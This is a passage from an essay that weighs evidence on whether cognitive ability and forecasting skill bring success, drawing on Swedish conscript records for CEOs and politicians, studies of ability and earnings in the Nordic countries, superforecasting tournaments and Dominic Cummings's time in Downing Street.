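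This evidence is cleaner than that from either study of firms, because the army measured the men's ability years before most of them bought a share. But the men were ordinary savers, and doing better than other savers doesn't show that someone could run a successful fund. Yan Lu, Sandra Mortal and Sugata Ray studied professionals in *Hedge Fund Hold'em* (2022) and found that hedge-fund managers who did well in poker tournaments also tended to earn better risk-adjusted returns. Skill at poker may help with investing, or success at both may depend on being calm and good with probabilities.

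### Rules, feedback and consent

Formal expertise helped most where the rules were fixed and results came quickly. A share trader may learn within a day whether an idea worked, and can try it again thousands of times. A telephone company that chose the wrong city in 1998 might not find out until years later, after it had built a network there. But fast feedback isn't enough on its own. The Texas companies had been through a full year of hourly auctions before the study began, and many still hadn't learned to bid well. Someone has to study the results, and the small companies didn't think that was worth paying for.

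A good trader also needs very little cooperation. Whoever sells Renaissance a share doesn't have to like the firm, trust it or even know who is buying. SpectrumCo only had to outbid its rivals for a licence. In politics, Kasparov needed votes and Varoufakis needed the agreement of Greece's creditors. LTCM needed nobody's approval to start its trades, but its debts gave its lenders a say in how long it could hold them, and it failed when it needed those lenders to wait.

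Money made this way can buy some influence over people, but others spend money to influence them too. In the 2016 American elections, Simons was one of the largest donors to the Democrats, and Mercer, by then co-chief executive of Renaissance, was one of the largest donors to the Republicans.

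## How intelligent are the people who reach the top of politics and business?

Sweden's conscript records cover nearly every man in the generations studied, so they are far better evidence of how intelligent successful people usually are than a few individual careers. Jim Simons and Robert Mercer turned mathematical talent into money and some political influence, but they are only two cases.

### What the army measured

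Men usually took the two-day examination at 18. A written test of cognitive ability covered inductive reasoning, vocabulary, technical knowledge and the ability to picture how a flat piece of metal would look when folded. The army converted the result to a scale from 1 to 9 on which each step is half a standard deviation. A 5 covers the middle 20% of men, a 6 the next 17%, a 7 the next 12%, an 8 the next 7% and a 9 the top 4%. The scale is symmetric, so a 1 covers the bottom 4%.

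Better results led to better postings, so most men had a reason to try. But the scale is coarse at the top, so the cleverest boy in an ordinary school class and a future winner of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, would probably both get a 9.

A psychologist also interviewed each conscript and rated his noncognitive ability from 1 to 9. Men scored well if they were persistent, outgoing and emotionally stable, showed initiative and took responsibility. Enthusiasm for the army did not raise the score. Men who had scored at least 5 on the written test received a separate score for leadership potential. The psychologists saw the written test results before the interview, so the scores are not fully independent. Among Swedish men, the cognitive and leadership scores correlate at 0.34.

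### Chief executives

*Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) used the records of 1.3 million men born between 1951 and 1978. About 26,000 of them ran a company at some point from 2004 to 2010. Their average cognitive score rose with company size, from 6.0 at companies with assets below 100 million kronor (about $13 million) to 7.2 at those with assets above 10 billion. Their average noncognitive score rose slightly more, from 6.1 to 7.4.

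The median chief executive of a large company (one in the top size group) scored higher than 83% of men in cognitive ability and 92% in noncognitive ability, and was taller than 74%. Adams and colleagues combined the three traits, weighting each by how well it predicted who became a chief executive. Noncognitive ability received 58% of the weight, cognitive ability 31% and height 12%, so a centimetre of height counted as much as about 0.9 IQ points. The median large-company chief executive was in the top 5% of men on the combined measure.

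Individual scores varied widely around these figures. Fewer than one in five large-company chief executives scored in the top 5% for cognitive ability, and about one in twenty scored below the average man.

Half of the large-company chief executives came from the top 5% of men on the combined traits. A man in that group was therefore about 20 times as likely as other men to run a large company. Men in the top 17% for cognitive ability alone were about five times as likely as other men to do so. These are big advantages, but the data included only 148 large-company chief executives, and more than 60,000 men had better traits than the median chief executive in that group. Even in the top 5%, a man had only about one chance in 800 of running a large company during those seven years.

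About 18,000 of the men with better traits than the median large-company chief executive worked in corporate management, including some 3,600 who ran smaller companies. For every large-company chief executive, more than 100 such men were lower down in management. Many able men never wanted the top job, but Adams and colleagues doubt that so many of these managers would have turned it down.

The ratio of 100 to one is less damning than it sounds, because 148 posts can't go to 18,000 managers however fairly companies choose. A better comparison is that if companies had chosen strictly by these three traits, only about 74 men would have had better traits than the median large-company chief executive. In fact, more than 60,000 did. Companies were evidently looking for qualities the army didn't measure, such as experience, or choosing partly by connections and luck.

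The traits also explained little of chief executives' high pay. In the study, those at large companies earned about 12 times as much as men outside the high-skill professions, and still earned 9.7 times as much after Adams and colleagues adjusted for the three traits. The traits accounted for only about a tenth of the pay premium, compared with about a quarter for doctors, lawyers and engineers.

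Competition for the top job is weaker in family firms. Heirs who ran the family company had an average cognitive score of 5.7, while outsiders hired to run family companies averaged 6.2. This fits the idea that boards select for ability when they can choose freely. The founders' average of 5.8 is harder to explain, because they had built their companies themselves, and their scores remained lower after Adams and colleagues allowed for company size. The army's tests didn't measure much of what founders need to succeed.

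It is also unclear whether abler chief executives run companies better. Adams and colleagues studied about 1,700 executives who had changed companies, which let them separate the executive's effect from the company's. The three traits explained hardly any of the differences in how these executives invested, borrowed or made acquisitions. Companies run by executives with higher cognitive scores had slightly lower operating profits, perhaps because struggling companies try harder to hire able people. The Swedish data are therefore much better evidence that ability helps people get the top job than that it helps their companies win.

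### Politicians

*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) linked the army's scores to records of everyone who ran for a Swedish municipal council or the national parliament from 1982 to 2010. The table compares their averages for 2011 with those of other occupations. The army's scores cover only men born between 1951 and 1980, while the earnings figures also include women.

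| Group | Cognitive score | Leadership score | Average earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing council candidates | 5.5 | 5.5 | 286 |
| Municipal councillors | 5.9 | 5.8 | 379 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 | 802 |
| CEOs, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 6.1 | 676 |
| CEOs, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 6.4 | 1,046 |
| CEOs, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 | 1,926 |
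| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 | 568 |
| Academic political scientists | 6.8 | 5.8 | 513 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 | 530 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 | 640 |

The average man scores about 5.1 on the cognitive test. Losing candidates scored 0.4 points higher, and councillors scored another 0.4 points above the losing candidates. Ability was therefore associated with both running for office and winning.

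In Sweden, however, winning a seat mostly depends on impressing one's party. Voters choose between party lists, and each party fills its seats largely in the order of its list. Candidates near the top of a list had higher scores than those further down, and the difference was larger in municipalities where elections were close, apparently because parties pick abler candidates when they have more to lose. Candidates also need little money. Most of those who campaign for personal votes in municipal elections spend less than $600, and their party or donors usually pay. Cognitive ability may matter less in countries where candidates need a fortune or a famous name.

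Family background does not explain most of councillors' advantage in cognitive ability and leadership. Dal Bó and colleagues compared politicians with their own brothers and found that councillors' lead over their brothers was 70% as large as their lead over the general population in cognitive ability, and 78% as large in leadership. Councillors' fathers were spread almost evenly across the income scale, although the fathers of members of parliament were somewhat richer than average.

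Swedish politicians were abler than the average citizen, although economists have often predicted the opposite because able people give up more income when they enter politics. These politicians had earned more than average before taking office, so they did have more to give up. Pay made some difference, since top local politicians were abler where mayors earned more compared with local people. But politicians were abler than the average citizen even in parties with almost no chance of filling a full-time post. Most politicians in those parties presumably cared about policy or enjoyed political life.

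To include women, Dal Bó and colleagues used a different measure, which compared each person's income with that of people of similar age, education and industry. On this measure, female politicians outscored other women by at least as much as male politicians outscored other men, especially among mayors and members of parliament.

### One table, two conclusions

The table supports the view that politics selects for ability, because scores rise at each step from losing candidate to member of parliament. It also supports the view that leaders are not the cleverest people in the country, because doctors, lawyers and academics all outscored mayors and members of parliament. Critics of AI-risk arguments, such as Barak and Edelman, have used this second point. Both views are correct, because the first compares politicians with the people they beat and the second with people who mostly never ran.

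The doctors' high average mainly reflects how Sweden selects them. Universities admit students on school grades, and medicine is very hard to get into, so admission selects strongly for something close to what the army's written test measured. Mayors aren't chosen that way, so, as with the shortage of physicist presidents, the 1.2-point gap between doctors and mayors doesn't show how doctors fare when they run for office.

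The occupations rank in a different order on leadership. Academic political scientists, who study power for a living, scored 0.6 points higher than mayors on the written test but 0.6 points lower on leadership. If the psychologists' leadership ratings measured something politics requires, many political scientists would probably struggle to win office despite their higher cognitive ability.

The scores also match power only roughly. Members of parliament score slightly higher than mayors, although Swedes commonly consider a mayor more influential than an ordinary member of parliament, since municipalities run schools, child care and elderly care and employ a fifth of the country's workers.

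### Do the best-paid people have the highest scores?

Income is another way to identify people at the top, and researchers disagree about what it shows. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, matched the Swedish army's cognitive test scores to the wages of 59,387 men. Average cognitive ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about 1 standard deviation above the mean. Men in the top 1% scored slightly lower than those just below them, although, according to Linköping University (2023), they earned twice as much as the next 2–3%.

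Keuschnigg and his co-authors measured only cognitive ability, so their evidence doesn't establish their conclusion that extreme success is "more likely driven by family resources or luck than by ability" (reported in Fortune, 2023). The University of Amsterdam (2023), where Bol works, acknowledged this limit. Persistence or social skill might explain the highest wages even if cognitive ability can't. Adams and colleagues found that noncognitive ability better predicted who became a chief executive.

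The sample was also much smaller than the full register, because most of the roughly 670,000 men who entered the Swedish labour market in the years covered did not meet the study's criteria. The blog Wash Park Prophet (2023) pointed out that the top 1% of the sample was only about 590 men, who may not yet have reached their highest earnings.

The economist Marko Terviö checked the result in Finland, which has similar military records. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, a preliminary note, used the scores and earnings of some 336,000 men in its strictest sample. As in the Swedish study, he averaged each man's earnings from age 35 to 45. The two countries looked almost identical below the top tenth of earners. But in Finland, average ability continued to rise, and rose faster near the top:

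| Position in the earnings distribution | Average position in cognitive ability |
|---|---|
| 80th percentile | about 60th percentile |
| 90th percentile | about 68th percentile |
| Top 1% | 80th percentile |

In the top 1% of earners, 29% of the men had the highest possible score. Noncognitive ability followed a similar curve.

The standard Finnish files replace each wage in the top 1% with the median wage of that group, which hides the differences among those earners. Terviö thought this could flatten the curve near the top, which would have made a plateau easier to find, but the curve was steep anyway.

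Terviö could only guess why the countries differed. Business owners can often take profits as capital income instead of wages, and the two countries may record this differently. Swedish men took the test before their service and Finnish men during the first weeks of theirs, so future top earners who didn't care about the test might have behaved differently in each country. Terviö could think of no economic mechanism that would make success work so differently in two such similar societies.

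A larger study in the *European Sociological Review* has since strengthened the Finnish result. Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Terviö examined more than 350,000 men each in Finland and Norway. According to their abstract, which Marginal Revolution reproduced in *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), ability rose most steeply at the very top of the earnings scale in both countries. Some high scorers earned very little, but hardly any of the top earners had very low scores. Terviö and Bratsberg (2024) released the code for the analysis.

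The plateau therefore looks like a Swedish exception, and nobody has explained it. The mix of occupations may be part of the reason. In the data that Adams and colleagues used, engineers earned 572,000 kronor a year on average and had a cognitive score of 7.1, and doctors earned 834,000 and scored 7.5. Chief executives of companies with assets of 100 million to 1 billion kronor earned about 1.8 million but scored only 6.6. The average score is therefore lower for these executives than for doctors, even though among chief executives scores rise almost in a straight line with pay. But Finland and Norway have doctors and engineers too, so this can't fully explain why Sweden differs.

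The studies differ more on the shape of the curve relating ability to earnings than on how clever top earners are. In Sweden, ability levelled off at about 1 SD above the mean. In Finland and Norway, the top 1% of earners scored about 1 SD above the median earner. The chief executives of Sweden's largest companies also averaged about 1 SD above the mean. As a group, these people are clearly brighter than average but nowhere near the limits of human ability.

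Even if ability levels off among the highest earners, extra ability could still bring higher pay. Keuschnigg and colleagues examined how able people are at each level of pay, but judging whether ability is useful requires knowing how much people earn at each level of ability. Terviö also examined this, and found that average earnings rose all the way up the ability scale, slightly more steeply at the top. Men in the top 1% for cognitive ability had wages among the country's top 1% in about 11% of the years he observed.

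Research on exceptionally able children supports the same conclusion. *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014) describes a study of American children who were in roughly the top 1% for ability at age 13. Those whose scores were about one in 10,000 or rarer were much more likely than the others to earn a doctorate, get tenure at a research university or register a patent. Terviö cites a finding that about 7% of the men in Finland with the best scores in visual reasoning became inventors, compared with fewer than 1% of those below the median. However, these are achievements in science and technology, and a patent gives its owner little authority over other people.

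The rewards for ability also change over time. Izadi and Tuhkuri (2024), in *Evolving Returns to Personality*, found that between 2001 and 2015 the value of cognitive skills in the Finnish labour market fell while that of noncognitive skills rose. Being outgoing gained value mostly for lower earners and people on the edge of employment, so the change may have little bearing on people at the top. In finance, pay rose enormously, but Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg, in *Since You’re So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart*, found no evidence in the Swedish records or American data that the industry's workers had become more able, either on average or at the top.

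### Leadership and job performance

Psychologists have studied leaders in many other settings, mostly by comparing people within the same organisation or group. In 2004, Timothy Judge, Amy Colbert and Remus Ilies pooled 151 samples and estimated the correlation between intelligence and leadership at 0.27, or 0.21 without an adjustment for range restriction, which shrinks a correlation when researchers study only people of similar ability. They noted that this was considerably lower than psychologists had thought.

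Judge and his co-authors also found that leadership was more closely related to how intelligent people seemed to others than to their scores on written tests. Part of that difference may be a halo effect, in which people assume that someone in charge must be clever. Test scores also mattered less for leaders under heavy stress, as leaders often are in wars and political crises.

A leader might be too intelligent for the people he leads. In 2017, John Antonakis, Robert House and Dean Simonton reported that ratings of 379 middle managers' leadership rose with intelligence up to an IQ of about 120 and then declined. The ratings came from the managers' colleagues and subordinates, so they measured how people perceived the managers rather than what the managers achieved. Adams and colleagues looked for a similar decline in the pay of Swedish chief executives and found none, even when they divided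 the top 4% of cognitive scores into quarters.

The best estimates of how well cognitive ability predicts performance across jobs in general have fallen. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put the correlation at 0.51, a figure that psychologists cited for decades. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier researchers had adjusted far too much for range restriction, and lowered the estimate to 0.31. Structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same questions, predicted performance better, at 0.42. A year later, Sackett and different colleagues examined only studies from this century and arrived at 0.22 for cognitive ability. They suggested that jobs may have changed, with more teamwork and fewer factory jobs in the recent studies. Most of this research measured performance by supervisors' ratings, and supervisors may not notice or reward good reasoning.

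### America's elite

The psychologist Jonathan Wai produced the best-known figures on leaders in the United States. In 2013 he estimated that about 39% of the chief executives of the 500 largest American companies were probably in the top 1% for cognitive ability, as were about 41% of senators and 21% of members of the House of Representatives. In Sweden, by contrast, only 17% of large-company chief executives were in even the top 4%.

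Some of the difference may be real, because the largest American companies are bigger than the largest Swedish ones and can choose from more candidates. But Wai had no test scores for the people he studied. He counted those who had attended universities and graduate schools whose students typically have very high scores, and assumed that they were as able as their classmates. Selective American universities also favour athletes and the children of former students and donors, groups that may well include many future executives and senators.

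Attending an elite university is also a poor measure of ability for this purpose because it can itself advance a career. A future senator who went to Harvard met potential donors and colleagues there, and these contacts would have helped him even if his test scores had been mediocre. The Swedish army gave its conscripts no such advantage, since it didn't tell them their exact scores.

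## Do superforecasters turn accurate forecasts into success?

Forecasting tournaments test reasoning about real wars, elections and economies, which is much closer to the work of politicians and executives than the Swedish army's written test was. Of all the kinds of formal strategic expertise, skill at forecasting should therefore be the most likely to help in politics, business or war.

The best evidence comes from a forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the American intelligence agencies, paid five university teams to compete at assigning accurate probabilities to world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won by a wide margin every year. The project collected over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers on more than 500 questions,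 according to *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019).

### How the tournament worked

IARPA chose the questions, such as whether Bashar al-Assad would remain president of Syria through 31 January 2012 and whether the rating agency Moody's would downgrade Greece's debt in autumn 2011. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports that IARPA looked for questions for which a reasonable probability lay between 10% and 90%. Questions stayed open for just over three months on average, and forecasters could change their probabilities as often as they liked.

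IARPA graded the forecasts with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities and what happened. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 90% chance, and so a 10% chance of not happening. If it happens, the score is

(0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02.

If it doesn't happen, the score is

(0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62.

Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score. Answering 50% to every yes-or-no question always earns 0.5.

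Under this rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.42 by saying so. Claiming certainty would worsen the expected score to 0.6, because it carries a 30% chance of scoring 2, the worst possible result, and a 70% chance of a perfect 0.

### How good were the superforecasters?

After the first year, the project took its 60 most accurate volunteers, about the top 2%, called them superforecasters and put them in five teams of twelve. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, compared their second-year Brier scores with those of other volunteers, on questions that stayed open for at least a month:

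| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Ordinary teams, trained in probability | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The superforecasters were about as accurate in a question's first week as untrained people working alone were in its last.

As a group, the first year's winners had scores that did not fall back towards the average in the second year. The scores should have fallen if the winners had merely been lucky. Some individuals dropped out of the top 2%, but about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Across all the volunteers, accuracy in one year correlated with accuracy in the next at 0.65.

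Some of the superforecasters' advantage probably came from how the project treated them. The project gave them a flattering title and excellent teammates, and they worked extremely hard, making 7.8 forecasts per question while members of ordinary teams made 1.6. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) acknowledge in *Forecasting Tournaments* that they don't know how well ordinary forecasters would have done with the same encouragement.

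Statistics also contributed a lot to the project's victory. Tetlock and his co-authors credit recruitment, training and teamwork with improvements of about 10% each, and their method of combining forecasts with another 35%. That method gave more weight to people with good records and then moved the average closer to 0% or 100%. If ten people with different evidence each forecast 70%, together they usually have grounds for more than 70%. The best of these combined forecasts were on the right side of 50% on 86% of days.

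Luck affected even the best forecasters in the tournament. In September 2011, IARPA asked whether a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the usual rate for such events, and sensibly lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than untrained people working alone, who scored 1.31.

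### Which traits went with accuracy?

Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, examined 743 volunteers who had forecast in both of the first two years:

| Trait, condition or habit | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Frequent updating of forecasts | 0.49 |
| Time spent thinking before a forecast | 0.30 |
| Membership of a team | 0.30 |
| Score on a test of abstract reasoning | 0.23 |
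| Political knowledge | 0.22 |
| Training in probability | 0.17 |
| Open-mindedness | 0.10 |

The figure for updating needs careful interpretation because forecasting gets easier as the deadline approaches, and people who keep revising their forecasts benefit from late news. When Mellers and colleagues counted only each person's first forecast, the effect of updating disappeared, but the other relationships remained.

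A correlation of 0.23 for reasoning is close to what psychologists have found for leadership and job performance. But the volunteers all had degrees, and they scored almost as well as students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a short test of trick questions, so cognitive ability would probably matter more in a sample of the whole population.

Reasoning ability also mattered less as the tournament went on. Its correlation with accuracy was 0.22 on the first 50 questions and 0.10 on the last 50. Mellers and her co-authors had predicted that the correlation would fall if practice makes up for differences in ability. By that account, a very clever newcomer has an advantage, but somewhat less able people can largely catch up with practice.

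### Clocks, clouds and the far future

Tetlock and Gardner (2015), in *Ten Commandments for Aspiring Superforecasters*, advise forecasters to choose questions where effort improves the forecast. These lie between "clocklike" questions, which a rule of thumb can answer, and "cloud-like" ones, which cannot be answered even with sophisticated models. Their example of a hopeless question was who would win the 2028 American presidential election. They point out that nobody in 1940 could have predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, then an unknown colonel, would win in 1952. They thought one could at least narrow the 2016 race to a few plausible contenders in March 2015, three months before Donald Trump announced his candidacy.

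The advice makes sense for volunteers, who could skip any question and on average skipped about two in five. A head of government can't decline to respond to an invasion just because the outcome is hard to predict. Tetlock and Gardner also list oil prices and currency markets among things reputed to be radically unpredictable, and a small advantage in forecasting either would be worth a fortune.

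According to AI Impacts, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead. But few of the tournament's questions covered events much more than a year away. In Tetlock's earlier study of 284 experts, accuracy fell most of the way to chance for forecasts five years ahead.

The decline depends on the subject. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The researchers chose things that seldom change, to give the experts a chance of being right. Specialists were better than generalists at forecasting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at forecasting which borders would move.

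Little other evidence covers such long periods. Luke Muehlhauser's *How feasible is long-range forecasting* (2019) looked for the track record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead, and found that most were too vague to score and few came with probabilities. A leader who plans over decades therefore has almost no way of knowing whether an adviser is good at forecasting that far ahead.

### Superforecasters on artificial intelligence

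In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that Tetlock helped to found, asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity, including AI. The tournament had 172 questions, and by September 2025 the institute could score 38 of them. Its report, Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, compares the probabilities that each group had given to the AI results that actually occurred:

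| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. Their Brier scores on the Olympiad question look close, at 1.91 for the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% and 1.67 for the experts' forecast of 8.6%. But someone who sold bets on a gold medal at the superforecasters' probability would have lost about $42 for every dollar taken in, compared with about $11 at the experts' probability.

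These four results are not independent, because faster progress in language models would have raised all four scores. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The superforecasters' caution about change helped them elsewhere. Their median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

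Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two crude rules, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the medians didn't clearly beat the trend rule. The institute notes that such rules work well for unlikely events and quantities that change slowly, which many of the questions concerned.

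### Can they make money from it?

The tournament studies measured superforecasters' accuracy but didn't track whether they prospered in betting, investment or business. There is some evidence comparing them with prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs. Kokotajlo quotes Tetlock's estimate that teams of superforecasters were 15% to 30% more accurate than these markets. Tetlock also said the project had outperformed a market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information by 25% or 30%.

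Beating a research market on accuracy is easier than making a living from a real one, where traders with money at stake have a strong reason to correct a wrong price. A bettor's profit depends on knowing more than the price reflects. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a government falls, and the true chance of that is 65%. A forecaster who knows this makes 5 cents per contract on average when the price is 60 cents, but nothing when it is 65 cents, even if the forecaster is much more accurate than the public.

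Tetlock also co-founded Good Judgment, a firm that has sold superforecasters' services since 2015. In *How accurate are the Superforecasters*, the firm advertises that superforecasters beat rival research teams in IARPA's tournament by 35% to 72%. Clients evidently find the forecasts worth paying for. But a company selling forecasts has an incentive to publicise its successes, and beating other forecasters doesn't show whether its clients made more money or better decisions.

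### Getting governments to listen

In 1961 President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to assess a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. They put the odds of success at about 30%, but wrote that the plan had "a fair chance", which Kennedy reportedly took as encouragement. The general who wrote the phrase later thought it had contributed to the disaster, according to a 2019 chapter by Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues. Kennedy might have called off the landing if the Chiefs had given him the number, although presidents have gone ahead at worse odds.

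The same chapter reports that half a century later, American intelligence analysts still seldom gave numerical probabilities. In 2015 the National Intelligence Council recommended a scale with seven verbal categories, from "remote" to "almost certainly". Such a scale loses information, since superforecasters' predictions became measurably less accurate when researchers rounded them even to the nearest 10%. The American government was therefore slow to use the best forecasting methods, which it had paid to discover. The British government later set up an internal tournament in which officials, diplomats and academics forecast anonymously and debate one another's reasoning (Arc Digital, *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar*).

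### Dominic Cummings in Downing Street

In January 2020, Dominic Cummings, chief adviser to the British prime minister Boris Johnson, began a more direct attempt to bring forecasters into power. He wrote on his blog that he wanted to hire data scientists, economists, software developers and "weirdos and misfits with odd skills". He hoped the recruits would make his role largely redundant within a year.

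One of them was Andrew Sabisky, a 27-year-old who called himself a superforecaster. He seems to have worked as a contractor on an unnamed project, according to Woodcock's *This isn't the end for Dominic Cummings' Whitehall shake-up*, which also describes the recruitment as an attempt to bypass normal civil service procedures. In February journalists found Sabisky's earlier comments on eugenics and race, including a claim that black people were intellectually inferior to white people. At one briefing, Johnson's spokesman declined 32 times to disavow them (PoliticsHome's *Downing Street adviser quits amid row over past comments on eugenics, race*). Sabisky resigned within hours, complaining of "a giant character assassination".

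When reporters asked Cummings the next day whether he regretted the appointment, he told them to read Tetlock's *Superforecasting* instead of "political pundits who don't know what they're talking about" (BusinessLIVE's *Top Boris Johnson adviser defends political forecaster amid racial row* (2020)). Even someone without forecasting expertise could probably have predicted the scandal from what Sabisky had already written.

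We can learn very little from the affair about the value of forecasting in government, because Sabisky left over his opinions before anyone could judge his forecasts. Other recruits were more conventional. LittleSis, a database of powerful people and their connections, lists Alison Wolf, an education specialist in the House of Lords, and the chemist Vernon Gibson, both on short contracts.

Cummings left Downing Street that November, after a struggle over who should become Johnson's chief of staff. He had hoped his recruits would make him redundant within the year, but that was not why he left. The journalist Robert Hutton, in a collection of commentary called *Dominic Cummings* (2020), thought it would be hard to find anyone else so determined "to have a fight with absolutely everyone". Cummings's authority as an adviser depended on Johnson's support, and he had few other allies when he lost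 it.

His campaign record is much better. In 2004 he helped run the campaign against an elected assembly for north-east England, which 78% of voters rejected. In 2016 he directed Vote Leave, which won the referendum on leaving the European Union with 52% of the vote, against the advice of the prime minister and most economists. He was also Johnson's chief adviser when the Conservatives won a large majority in December 2019, although Isaac Levido ran that campaign. But he lasted only eight months as the Conservative Party's director of strategy in 2002.

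Cummings's two referendum victories are more than most strategists achieve, and they show that people who think hard about strategy don't always fail in politics. But they are weak evidence that forecasting skill leads to success, because he had no forecasting tournament score to compare with his results. He studied history, and he brought to his campaigns mainly a talent for simple messages and an unusual willingness to offend his own side. The 2016 vote was also close. The result would have been reversed if about 640,000 people, or 2% of those who voted, had switched sides.

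The referendum suited his talents better than government did. It had one question and a fixed date, and his small team could largely ignore people who disliked him. In Downing Street he needed ministers, officials and members of parliament to cooperate for years.

### From a forecast to a decision

As in the Euphrates dispute, even a correct forecast is worth little if it doesn't change what someone does. Suppose an exporter can insure a $1 million cargo against war for $50,000. The insurance is worth buying if the chance of loss is above 5%. Correcting the estimate from 20% to 12% makes it much more accurate, but the exporter should buy the insurance either way. A correction from 6% to 4% is much smaller, yet it saves the exporter $10,000 on average, because it's now better not to insure.

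Forecasters in IARPA's tournament answered questions that other people had chosen. A company or government has to decide for itself which questions matter, and the ones it most needs to answer are usually about its own choices. IARPA did include a few questions about the effects of a choice. For one, forecasters estimated how likely North Korea was to test a nuclear weapon if a United Nations committee extended its sanctions list, and how likely if the committee did not.

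Such forecasts are hard to check because the committee either extends the sanctions list or doesn't, and nobody learns what would have happened otherwise. The committee might extend the list because it has seen signs of a coming test. A forecaster could then be right to give a higher probability of a test after new sanctions, even if the sanctions made a test less likely. A diplomat deciding whether to propose sanctions needs to know their effect, and a forecaster with an excellent Brier score may be no better than anyone else at estimating it.

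## Why can a real advantage look weak in the data?

Most of the correlations between reasoning ability and success in forecasting, leadership and ordinary jobs lie between 0.2 and 0.3. Reasoning may not matter much in these fields. But a large advantage can also produce a small correlation, because a correlation depends on which people researchers compare and how often those people compete.

### Comparing able people with one another

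Range restriction, the shrinking of a correlation among people of similar ability, can be large. Suppose ability and success correlate at r in the whole population, and a group's ability scores are only u times as spread out as the population's. The correlation within the group is then

r′ = ru ÷ √(1 − r² + r²u²).

Suppose that ability and success are both measured in population SDs, and that an extra SD of ability adds r to success inside the group, as it does outside. Inside the group, ability then contributes r²u² to the variance of success (the square of its SD) instead of r², while everything else still contributes 1 − r². The correlation inside the group is ru, the SD of the part of success that comes from ability, divided by the total SD of success.

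For example, if r = 0.5 and a profession has u = 0.4, the correlation within the profession is 0.2 ÷ √0.79, or about 0.22. That is less than half of r, even though an extra SD of ability helps members of this profession as much as it helps anyone else.

Real groups often vary more than that. Cognitive scores among the chief executives of large Swedish companies had an SD of 1.21 points, compared with 1.93 for all men, so the ratio u was about 0.63. At that ratio, a correlation of 0.5 would fall only to 0.34.

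Ability also seems to remain valuable among chief executives. In the data that Adams and colleagues used, an extra standard deviation of cognitive ability went with about 13% higher pay among chief executives and about 10% among men in general. The comparison is rough, because the second figure also adjusts for working in a few well-paid professions. Yet cognitive ability, noncognitive ability, height, age and calendar year together accounted for only 9% of the variation in chief executives' pay.

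Researchers often reverse the formula to estimate the correlation in the whole population. R Documentation's *Correct correlations for restriction of range*, a manual page for statistical software, calls this correction Thorndike Case 2. The correction needs a good estimate of u. If researchers observe a correlation of 0.22 and believe u is 0.4, they report about 0.5. If u is really 0.8, the right answer is about 0.28. Sackett and his colleagues found a mistake of this kind in the older estimates for job performance.

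The correction also has stricter requirements. According to Gross and Fleischman's *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated*, it works if success rises in a straight line with ability and varies by the same amount at every level of ability, and if ability alone decides who gets into the group. Chief executives don't meet the last condition, because companies don't choose them by test score alone.

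*Right-Tail Range Restriction*, a paper on the study of experts, describes how some psychologists concluded from weak correlations among experts that cognitive ability plays no part in becoming one. Their critics recommend testing people at every level of skill. If range restriction explains a weak correlation, the correlation should rise as researchers include less able people, while the benefit of an extra point of ability should stay about the same. If ability doesn't matter, the correlation will stay weak even in the wider sample.

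### The most successful person is rarely the ablest

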